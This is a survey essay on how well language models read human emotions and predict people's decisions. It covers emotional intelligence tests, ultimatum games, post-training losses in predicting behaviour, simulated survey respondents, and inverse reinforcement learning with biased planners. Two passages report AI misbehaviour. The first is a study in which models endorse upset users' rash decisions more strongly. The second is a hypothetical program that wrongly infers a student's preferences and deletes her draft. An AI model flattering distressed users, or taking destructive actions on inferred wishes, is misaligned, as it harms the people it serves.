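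A model's reports about feelings may also have little to do with its choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, models rated how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel. When they rated one outcome at a time, eight of nine assistant models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. On average, Gemini 3 Flash gave small gains 76% of the maximum rating and small losses 19%. People in the same task rate gains and losses about equally. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, their ratings became nearly proportional to the money. One then rated gains and losses about equally, and the other rated losses more strongly.

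These ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the sums of money did. In the human experiment behind the task, Caroline Charpentier and colleagues had found that feelings predicted people's choices better than the sums of money did. A developer could therefore build a simulated investor that describes the pain of a loss convincingly but whose trades don't reflect that pain.

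### Predicting what other people feel

Models do much better when asked directly about other people's emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. The models' training text may have included these published tests, but a more systematic study used new material.

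Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, generated 1,280 questions from 20 short stories. In one story, Amy wants to attend the local state college, thinks she can influence the admissions decision, and is rejected. A question might ask what Amy feels, or give her feeling and ask which college she wanted. The second kind requires inverse inference from an emotion rather than a choice. The researchers put the questions to 567 people and three models, and counted how often their answers matched the majority's.

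When choosing among four emotions in stories like Amy's, people chose the majority's answer 64% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 62% of the time. When inferring whether characters thought they had control over events, Claude matched the majority 87% of the time and people 73%. A model can match the majority more often than the average person does because individuals often disagree with the majority. Claude did worse than people at inferring whether a character felt safe, scoring 61% to their 70%. Guessing would have scored 50%.

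Step-by-step reasoning raised the models' agreement with people by about 7 percentage points, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiment with gambles it pushed predictions towards expected value. The difference makes sense because working out what Amy feels requires reasoning about her goals and beliefs, and the people who answered probably did so too.

But Amy does not exist, so nobody can check what she felt. The scores measure agreement with other observers, who may share the same mistakes. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) used a harder standard, comparing the judgments of human readers and language models with the emotions that writers attached to their own posts. For both groups, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models did better than the human readers on most emotions but were still fairly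 poor judges of what writers felt.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) found a similar gap in emotion-recognition systems trained on observers' labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the systems scored about 0.3 for how pleasant speakers said they felt and about 0 for how stirred up they felt. The score for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people spoke about something that mattered to them personally. That is encouraging for an assistant whose users are discussing their own lives. But the near-zero score for how stirred up people felt is a serious weakness, because this may be what distinguishes a decision made in anger from a casual complaint.

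A model that can name a person's emotion must still predict how it will affect their decision. The closest test of this is *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, in which models predicted the individual decisions of 1,648 people from their demographic details and earlier conversation. The GPT-4 models were more accurate than GPT-5. However, the experiment varied how much mental effort the conversation took, not how people felt.

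No published study seems to have tested whether models can predict the choices of people who have been made afraid or angry in an experiment. In a simple test, researchers could induce fear in one group and anger in another, let both bet real money, and have a model predict what share of each group would gamble. Comparing the predicted difference between the groups with the actual one would show whether the model gets both its direction and its size right.

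### Refusing an unfair offer

Even a perfect forecast of an emotional choice would not show whether the choice reflects what the person wants. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, say $10, and the other can accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In Colin Camerer's 2003 survey of the experiments, people refused offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time.

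Refusing is perfectly rational for someone who cares about fairness. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that, for a player who gets the smaller share, is

U = own share − α × (other's share − own share)

where α measures how much the player minds being behind. Suppose the offer is $2 and the proposer keeps $8. With α at 0.5, accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so she refuses and gets 0. With α at 0.3, accepting is worth 0.2, so she takes the money.

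Incidental emotions, which are unrelated to the offer, can also distort a player's response to it. Katia Harlé and Alan Sanfey found in 2007 that sad people refused unfair offers more often than people in a neutral mood. If a sad film raises a player's α from 0.3 to 0.5 for ten minutes, an assistant that learns from her refusal will overestimate how much she normally cares about fairness.

A player's anger at the offer itself is harder to dismiss, because it is a response to how the proposer treated her. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found that players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 60% to 80% when they had to wait about ten minutes. Much of the refusal therefore depends on answering immediately. But the later answer isn't necessarily the true one. The empathy gap works in both directions, so a player who has calmed down may underestimate how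 much the insult mattered to her.

When Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser let players send the proposer a message along with their decision, players refused 32% of offers of a fifth or less, compared with 60% when they couldn't send one. Many players apparently wanted to tell the proposer off, and without messages they could do so only by refusing. An observer who saw only the game without messages would have overestimated how much players cared about an equal split.

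A reasonable test is whether the player would stand by the refusal after calming down and learning where her feeling came from. A refusal caused by sadness from a film would usually fail this test, while one caused by anger at a deliberate insult might pass. Tak and colleagues note that emotions affect people more when the source is not obvious, so pointing it out may help. The test still requires asking her because, as with other choices, a single refusal doesn't show whether she acted on her values or made a mistake.

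Language models seem to exaggerate this kind of anger as well. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had models and people watch one player divide 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could give up a stated number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more when the division was more unequal, and less when they had to give up more points to do so. The models' punishment jumped as soon as a division was unequal, even at 16 to 14, and stayed high. The number of points they had to give up also affected them less than it affected people, although the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to human behaviour than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

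Both people and models punished more when they were asked to rate their emotions before deciding. Once a model has written that it is very upset, punishing is the more consistent way to continue the text, so the effect in models need not involve anything like a feeling.

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested whether a user's emotional state affects the advice AI models give. It presented six commercial models with premature decisions to change career, expand a business or emigrate, and scored how strongly each model endorsed them on a scale from 0 to 100. The user's emotional state significantly changed the advice of five models. It raised endorsement by 22.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.2 for GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus's endorsement did not change significantly. The study used only three scenarios, and an automated system did the scoring.

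Distress can be a good reason to leave a job. But an upset user who writes late at night that she is about to resign will find it hard to judge how she will feel about it next week. An assistant that becomes more encouraging as she becomes more upset treats the strength of her feeling as proof of what she wants. It could instead take her complaint seriously and ask whether her resignation letter can wait until morning.

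## What text teaches about people and what later training removes

A language model may misjudge people because the text it first learns from misrepresents how they decide. In that case, developers need better records of what people do. Or the model may learn a fairly good picture of people from the text, then lose part of it in post-training, when it is turned into an assistant. If so, developers could go back to the base model or change what post-training rewards.

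### Why text may misrepresent decisions

Liu and colleagues' point that editing removes mistakes applies to accounts of decisions as well as to arguments. A memoirist may describe her decision to emigrate in a page and leave out the months in which she changed her mind every evening. A model that had learned only from such books would underestimate how often people change their minds before they decide.

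Writers also report unusual events more often than ordinary ones. In 2013 the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme counted words in web text and found far more mentions of murder than of blinking. A man who bets his savings on one share may make the newspaper, while a neighbour who has kept the same savings account for thirty years will not. Because this habit makes people look more reckless than they are, while editing makes them look more sensible, text as a whole need not lead a model to overestimate how rational people are.

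People's own explanations are also unreliable because people often don't know why they chose as they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

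Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining why they chose a product rely on common ideas about what makes someone like a product. They noted that outsiders who only read about an experiment often guessed the same causes that its participants had reported. If that is right, a model trained on millions of explanations has learned which reasons people accept as good, and those reasons may be a poor guide to what causes people's decisions.

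Critics have narrowed this claim. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that many participants saw only one version of a situation, so they could not know what difference another version would have made. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts fairly accurately when they say them aloud during a task, and go wrong mainly when asked afterwards for causes. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stocking experiment itself. Shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and judged the later ones a little better, so position may have influenced their judgement without being the reason for their choice.

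The explanations people give after making a decision are still open to doubt. Memoirs, product reviews and forum posts are full of these explanations, but transcripts of people thinking aloud are rare.

But text also contains auction results, chess games, forum posts with the errors left in, and psychologists' descriptions of human biases. A model might learn a good deal about behaviour from these. Arguments about writing habits can't settle how much, but testing models against records of human behaviour, before and after post-training, can.

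### Predictions before and after post-training

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a dataset of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Researchers contributed the data after a public call. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to show whether each was an English word. Others involved gambles, economic games, moral dilemmas or memory tests.

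A model reads the transcript up to a response and gives a probability for what comes next. Binz and colleagues scored these probabilities by negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score is zero when p is 1 and rises steeply as p approaches 0, so a lower average means better predictions.

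Suppose 70 out of 100 people take a lottery ticket and the other 30 take a sure $6. The table shows how three forecasts would score.

| Forecast chance of taking the ticket | Score when a person takes the ticket | Score when a person takes the $6 | Average over 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 |

The 95% forecast favours the option most people take, but it scores worse than a coin toss because it gives that option a near-certain probability every time and is wrong 30 times. A model therefore scores better if it predicts how much people vary as well as what most of them do.

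Binz and colleagues tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, and compared each base model with its post-trained versions. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. Predictions worsened by an average of 0.11 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, 0.14 after reasoning training and 0.07 after training to process images.

These figures are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, so all three are very small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score from a reasoning model would be worse than one from its base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the training had made no difference. But some responses are much harder to predict than others, which widens the spread and shrinks d, so a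 model could be slightly worse on nearly every response and still have a small d.

The gap has grown in the one model family that Binz and colleagues followed over time. For instruction tuning, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, the base models in this family became better at predicting people. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release base versions of their leading models, so it is unknown whether the same is true of the most widely used assistants.

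The loss also depends on the task. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports average losses of 0.18 for language experiments, 0.12 for reasoning and only 0.06 for economic games. Much of the overall effect comes from tasks that have little to do with decisions, like judging whether "bunkpunk" is a word. Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training rewards correct answers and so overwrites the human shortcuts a base model has picked up. They did not test this, but it fits Ge and colleagues' finding that mathematical training makes models choose between gambles more like calculators.

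A simpler explanation is that post-trained models give more predictable answers, as the 95% forecast does, and so miss the variety in what people do. Binz and colleagues argue that this can't be the full explanation. If post-training only made a model more confident, the answer it rated most likely would stay the same, just as the 70% and 95% forecasts both favour the ticket, and would match the actual response as often as before. On experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models' top answers matched less often. This rules out overconfidence as the sole cause but doesn't show how much of the gap it explains. Softening every model's probabilities by a fitted amount before scoring them would help to measure that, but Binz and colleagues report no such test.

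The test format did not put the post-trained models at a disadvantage. All the models in the main comparison read plain transcripts, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. When Binz and colleagues added the markers, the post-trained models did even worse.

But part of the gap could reflect the post-trained models' own choices. When a base model reaches the words "You press", it continues a record of someone's session. An assistant has learned to treat "you" as meaning itself, so it may partly answer the question instead of predicting what the participant answered. Explicitly asking it to predict the participant might narrow the gap.

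### Training on experimental choices

Post-training causes at least part of the error, but a base model can predict people better than its assistant version and still predict them badly. Researchers can see what text leaves out by training a base model on records of behaviour and measuring how much it improves.

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and other colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known attempt. They trained the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a forerunner of Psych-201 with 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. During training, they scored the model only on how well it predicted people's responses, not the surrounding instructions or descriptions.

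When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments that were new to it, its predictions were better by an average of 0.28, twice the size of the loss from reasoning training. The standard error is 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even the low end would mean that post-training doesn't have to make a model less human, because the effect depends on what the training rewards.

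Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, put 14 smaller base models through the same kind of training. They tested the models on new participants in experiments used for the training. The average negative log-likelihood of the largest model, Qwen3-14B, fell from 0.647 before training to 0.509 afterwards, where lower is better. This means the probability it gave to people's actual responses rose from about 52% to about 60%. The model evidently learned something it had not learned from text, but some of that was probably the rules and patterns of the experiments, which a model could learn without learning anything general about people.

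Centaur's critics suspect that it relies on shortcuts of this kind. A participant who has pressed the left key ten times in a row will probably press it again, so a program can predict the next press without any information about what the keys do. Two 2025 papers, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the task instructions, or with nothing but the participant's earlier choices. Each paper covered only four experiments.

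Namazova and colleagues objected to using Centaur as a simulated participant. In the usual test, Centaur predicts each response from the person's real history up to that point. When it generated a whole session by itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. A simulated customer also has to be generated without a real person's earlier choices to correct it.

Oh and Gobet examined in 27 experiments whether models took the shortcut of predicting participants' choices only from their earlier ones. They replaced the details of what participants saw, and of the feedback they received, with generic wording, but kept the layout and the earlier choices. A model using the shortcut would have predicted just as well as before, but the change removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance.

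This is good evidence that the models use the content of an experiment, but the 75.7% probably overstates how much. A model that merely lacks information should do as well as guessing, so doing worse suggests that the strange wording also confused the models. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the trials, and this check is easier to interpret. Shuffling made no difference in an experiment with independent trials but harmed predictions in one where the order depended on earlier responses.

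The study also tested how large such a model has to be. For new people in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, provided training could adjust enough of them. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the 14 trained models beat an untrained Qwen3-14B. A psychologist studying a standard laboratory task could therefore use a tiny model, but a bank would have little reason to trust that model to predict people's mortgage decisions.

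Training on more varied experiments may help more than adding participants. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of participants in the same 160 experiments, each doubling brought a smaller improvement. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used a different collection of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments. After training, their best model's predictions for new studies matched the spread of people's answers 36% more closely.

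### Predicting the average effect of an experiment

Ordinary assistants can still do well when the task is to predict averages. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants, for their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*. In a typical survey experiment, different groups see different messages, and researchers compare their answers. The team had GPT-4 play the participants in each group and took the difference between the groups' average answers as the model's forecast of the effect.

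GPT-4's forecasts of 469 effects from social science experiments correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered the results.

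However, the forecasts were about twice as large as the actual effects, as Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary. Forecasts can be this far off and still correlate highly with the results. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is perfect, even though every prediction is double the true effect. A campaigner could use these forecasts to pick the best message but would expect twice the gain it would produce. Halving the forecasts would help, as long as the exaggeration is similar in the next study. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, human forecasters exaggerate effects too.

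Accuracy fell in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though it remained comparable to the accuracy of pooled experts. Models are also less accurate when an effect depends on circumstances, as the effect of anger on risk-taking does. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the simple effects but only 47% of those that depended on a second factor.

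### Predicting public opinion

It is harder to forecast what share of people hold an opinion than how a message changes that share. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared three surveys of Americans with answers from "digital twins", simulated respondents that each represent one real person. The twins ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with detailed profiles. According to Pew's *Methodology* (2026), each twin answers independently, so twins with similar profiles can still disagree.

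Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the human results by an average of 12 percentage points. The twins put approval of President Trump at 46%, compared with 34% among the people surveyed, and the share of adults who had heard a lot about data centres at 3%, compared with 25%.

A lack of recent news could explain the answer about data centres, and newer information might correct it. This explanation is less convincing for the approval rating, because pollsters had published figures on it for years. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously.

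Pew's findings seem to contradict the *Nature* paper, possibly in part because an error that affects both groups in an experiment equally cancels out when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. If a speech raises approval from 34% to 38% and a model predicts a rise from 46% to 50%, the model is 12 points too high both times but correct about the 4-point effect. The studies also used different models and questions, which may explain some of the contrast.

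Simulated answers can still be useful alongside real ones. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka call simulation an unreliable replacement for participants and instead study ways to add a model's predictions to human data. In the *Nature* paper, combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's forecasts worked better than using either alone.

### Predicting one person

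A model can forecast an average perfectly without being able to predict what any individual will decide. If a message raises support from 50% to 54%, a correct forecast of both figures doesn't show whose minds the message changed.

Developers often try to make a model imitate a particular person by describing that person in the prompt, a technique called persona prompting. Binz and colleagues tested it by placing a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results when available. The effect on predictions was practically zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. It was no larger in studies of development, where behavior is known to differ with age.

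One reason may be that the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which could be more informative than their age. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a model given only a profile.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a Columbia University study later published in *Science Advances*, provides that test using digital twins. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), the researchers gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including their personality, finances and results on cognitive tests. They then compared the twins' answers with the people's on 164 new measures.

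On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. A model given 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, one with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Most of the accuracy therefore came from general patterns in how people answer. Similarly, a forecaster who guesses that every adult sleeps seven hours will usually be close but can't tell a good sleeper from an insomniac.

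Correlation is a better measure of how well twins capture differences between people, and by that measure the full profile helped a little. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.197 with the full profile and 0.145 with 14 facts. People are inconsistent, so a perfect correlation isn't a fair target, but 0.197 is low even compared with the 0.55 correlation between the answers Tversky and Kahneman's students gave in different sessions.

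The twins also resembled each other too much. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي حاول صنع «نسخة رقمية» من الإنسان... فماذا حدث؟* reports that their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

On questions with a correct answer or a logical trap, the twins were more rational than the people they represented. According to InternetUA, they copied irrational behaviour only when the question came from classic research in their training data. The model seems to have learned from text that people fall for certain famous problems, but not to expect the same mistakes in unfamiliar ones. A developer who tests a simulated person on textbook biases could therefore get a reassuring result that does not hold for new decisions.

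A study of 1,511 Serbian adults found the same weakness in predictions of how people would react to social media posts. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports that 27 models were right 70.7% of the time on average, while always guessing the most common reaction would have been right about 79.3% of the time. In a second test, the models only had to predict whether each person would like or dislike a post. With likes and dislikes weighted equally, the best models scored about 65.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so they could tell individuals apart to some extent.

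## Working out what someone wants when they act against their own plans

A program could predict every cigarette a smoker will have and still be wrong about what she wants, because she may wish each day that she could stop. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give this example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They built a program that infers people's preferences from their behaviour, including behaviour that goes against those preferences.

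### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a record of someone's behaviour. Stuart Russell proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they argued that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a list of what to do in each situation. For example, a courier's wish to arrive quickly without crashing also applies on streets she has never ridden.

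Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. A robot built only to copy a skilled courier can work from a wrong reward function as long as it rides well, but an assistant that acts on the courier's behalf needs one that matches what she actually wants.

Behaviour alone seldom shows what someone wants. If someone walks from A to B, she may like B or dislike A, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. An algorithm therefore also needs an assumption about how people turn wishes into actions. Most methods assume noisy rationality, according to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). These methods would treat giving in to temptation as a random slip.

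### Why plans change

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Economists traditionally model this with exponential discounting, which multiplies the reward by γ^d, where d is the delay and γ is a number below 1. In this model, adding the same wait to two rewards shrinks both in the same proportion, so it never changes which one a person prefers.

Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It multiplies a reward by

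1 / (1 + k × d)

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1 and the delay is in days. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

The same thing can happen on the way to lunch. A doughnut gives a walker +10 when she eats it and −8 one step later, when she feels sick. A salad gives her +2 and then +6. The table shows what each meal is worth to her from different distances, with k = 1.

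| Distance | Doughnut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| Both meals three steps away | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 | 2/4 + 6/5 = 1.7 |
| Doughnut three steps away, salad five | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 | 2/6 + 6/7 = 1.2 |
| At the doughnut shop, salad two steps further on | 10/1 − 8/2 = 6 | 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.2 |

She sets off for the salad but eats the doughnut. Without discounting, the salad is worth 8 to her in total and the doughnut only 2.

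An observer who assumes she is consistent will conclude that she prefers doughnuts. Under the noisily rational model, someone who valued the doughnut at 2 and the other meal at 8 would choose the doughnut by mistake only about once in 400 lunches. If the observer initially thought she was equally likely to have these values or the reverse, seeing her choose one doughnut would lower the probability they assign to her true values from 50% to about 0.25%.

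An observer who knows about her discounting expects her to take the doughnut about 98% of the time once she is at the shop, so seeing her take it is hardly evidence that she doesn't prefer the salad. To work out her preference, the observer needs evidence from a moment when the doughnut was less tempting, such as her choice of route. If there was another doughnut shop closer to where she started, in the other direction, someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone there.

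### Temptation on a map

Evans and colleagues used a situation like this to test their program. On a small grid of streets, a person chooses between two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice heads for the café but turns off into a doughnut shop on the way, although the other branch is nearer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the doughnut shop.

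Economists call Alice a naive planner because she does not foresee that her preference will change. Beth is a sophisticated planner because she does. The program represents both with one formula for the expected utility of taking action a in situation s, at a delay of d steps from now:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U(s, a) is the immediate utility, s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the person expects to do there. Alice expects her future self to weigh the options as she does now, so she predicts a′ with the delay still counted from today. Beth predicts a′ with the delay reset to zero, as it will be when she reaches s′.

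Even a walker with foresight may choose the doughnut over the salad. If the walker in the earlier example were sophisticated, a detour that put the salad seven steps away would barely be worth taking, because the salad would be worth 0.92 to her and the doughnut 0.90. With one more step, the salad's value would fall to 0.82, and she would go straight for the doughnut.

The program isn't told whether the person is like Alice or like Beth. It tests many combinations of how much she values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, whether she discounts future rewards, in what way and how steeply, and how randomly she acts. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each combination is given the route she took, and so infers her preferences, beliefs and biases together.

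From Alice's route, the program infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it. But she can't like it much more, or she would have resisted the doughnuts. Beth's route could also mean that she wanted noodles, found the noodle shop closed and settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues also gave the program data on three trips by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for inconsistent plans inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as a random error.

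### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether these inferences were sensible by asking people to make them too. In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route, after two earlier trips that suggested she preferred the café. They then rated four explanations for the route, and rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

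In another experiment, 71 people saw a route without seeing the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations for it. They mentioned temptation less often than mistaken beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop, or simple preferences, such as liking one branch better. The program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest and also put temptation below the other two, because temptation explains these routes only if the person's liking for the café is within a narrow range.

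Finally, 50 people judged the three trips, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's probability of 0.59, but it is weak evidence of agreement. Their margin of error of 7 points already includes an even split, and if each person answered once, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points. A share of people is also different from a probability, because if every judge had been 59% sure that the person preferred the café, all of them would have chosen it.

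The first two experiments are more convincing. Their participants readily accepted weakness of will as an explanation when the story suggested it, whereas those in the candy experiment read the choices as rational. But Alice, like Amy, the rejected college applicant, is fictional, so nobody can check what she wanted. Evans and colleagues themselves call for tests that don't use human judgement as the standard.

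### Biases that mislead and biases that inform

Researchers can't look up a real person's reward function, and asking for it may produce a biased answer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided this problem by simulating the people, so they could compare the inferred reward function with the true one.

Their simulated people plan with variations on the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning several steps ahead:

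V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ × V(s′)]

The value V of a situation is the immediate reward r of the best action plus the value of the next situation discounted by a factor γ, both averaged over the possible outcomes. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of irrational planner by changing parts of this formula. For example, an optimist exaggerates the probability P of good outcomes, and a short-sighted planner uses a lower γ or looks only a few steps ahead.

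A program watched these planners in 20 small artificial worlds, with 64 possible reward functions in each. For seven of the eight kinds of bias, at some strength of the bias, a program that knew the bias exactly could learn more from the biased planner than from a perfectly rational one. The exception was a simplified version of the loss aversion in prospect theory.

Irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour because it may vary more with what the person wants. A perfectly consistent walker goes to the café whether she likes it slightly more than doughnuts or much more, but Alice's lapse shows that her preference for the café is fairly weak. Random errors also help. Someone who picks the coffee she likes less 12% of the time reveals how much she prefers the other one, which we couldn't tell if she never made that mistake.

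Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. A driver had to merge into traffic, and the program had to work out which of four reward functions she had. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between the same two cars whichever reward function she had, so the program typically gave the right answer a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. When she planned only three steps ahead, she drove off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The probability of the right answer then rose to about 50%.

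These results show that biases can reveal what someone wants, but not that they usually do. Biases made the program's task harder at many strengths, and the statistical comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, chosen after the results were in. The program also had an exact model of how each simulated person planned, which no assistant has for its user.

The results were much worse when the program wrongly assumed that every planner was noisily rational, and its conclusions could be less accurate than its starting guess. In one example, a short-sighted walker goes to a nearby reward because she can't see the one further away. The program assumes that she has seen both and infers that the distant reward can't be much better. The observer of the doughnut-eater makes the same mistake and ends up with a less accurate estimate than the initial 50%.

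An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. The program usually did better when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better than with noisy rationality when it mistook someone who looks only a few steps ahead for someone who discounts the future steeply, or the reverse. An assistant therefore needs to consider that its user might be impatient, though it may not need to know exactly how impatient she is.

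### Learning the bias from data

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that researchers can improve a model of human planning by adding known biases by hand or by learning the planner from data. When adding biases by hand, it is hard to choose the right one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who allows two weeks to write a paper, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that instead attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

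Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network. Since any behaviour fits many combinations of planner and reward function, they had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program is given the person's reward function for some of the tasks, or that the person plans nearly optimally.

When some rewards were known, the network learned how the person plans from 7,000 examples that specified what she wanted, then inferred what she wanted in 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted its model of the planner and its estimate of the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Without starting from a perfect planner, the inferred rewards were almost useless.

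The people were again simulated, and they moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares. There were six kinds: an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners. One version of each kind always took the action it thought best, and another made random errors. Shah and colleagues scored each method by having a perfect planner pursue the rewards the method inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the planner obtained. The table averages the scores for the two versions.

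| Method | No random errors | Random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal person | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assuming a noisily rational person | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that learns the planner, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that learns the planner, no rewards known | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation with an unbiased planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

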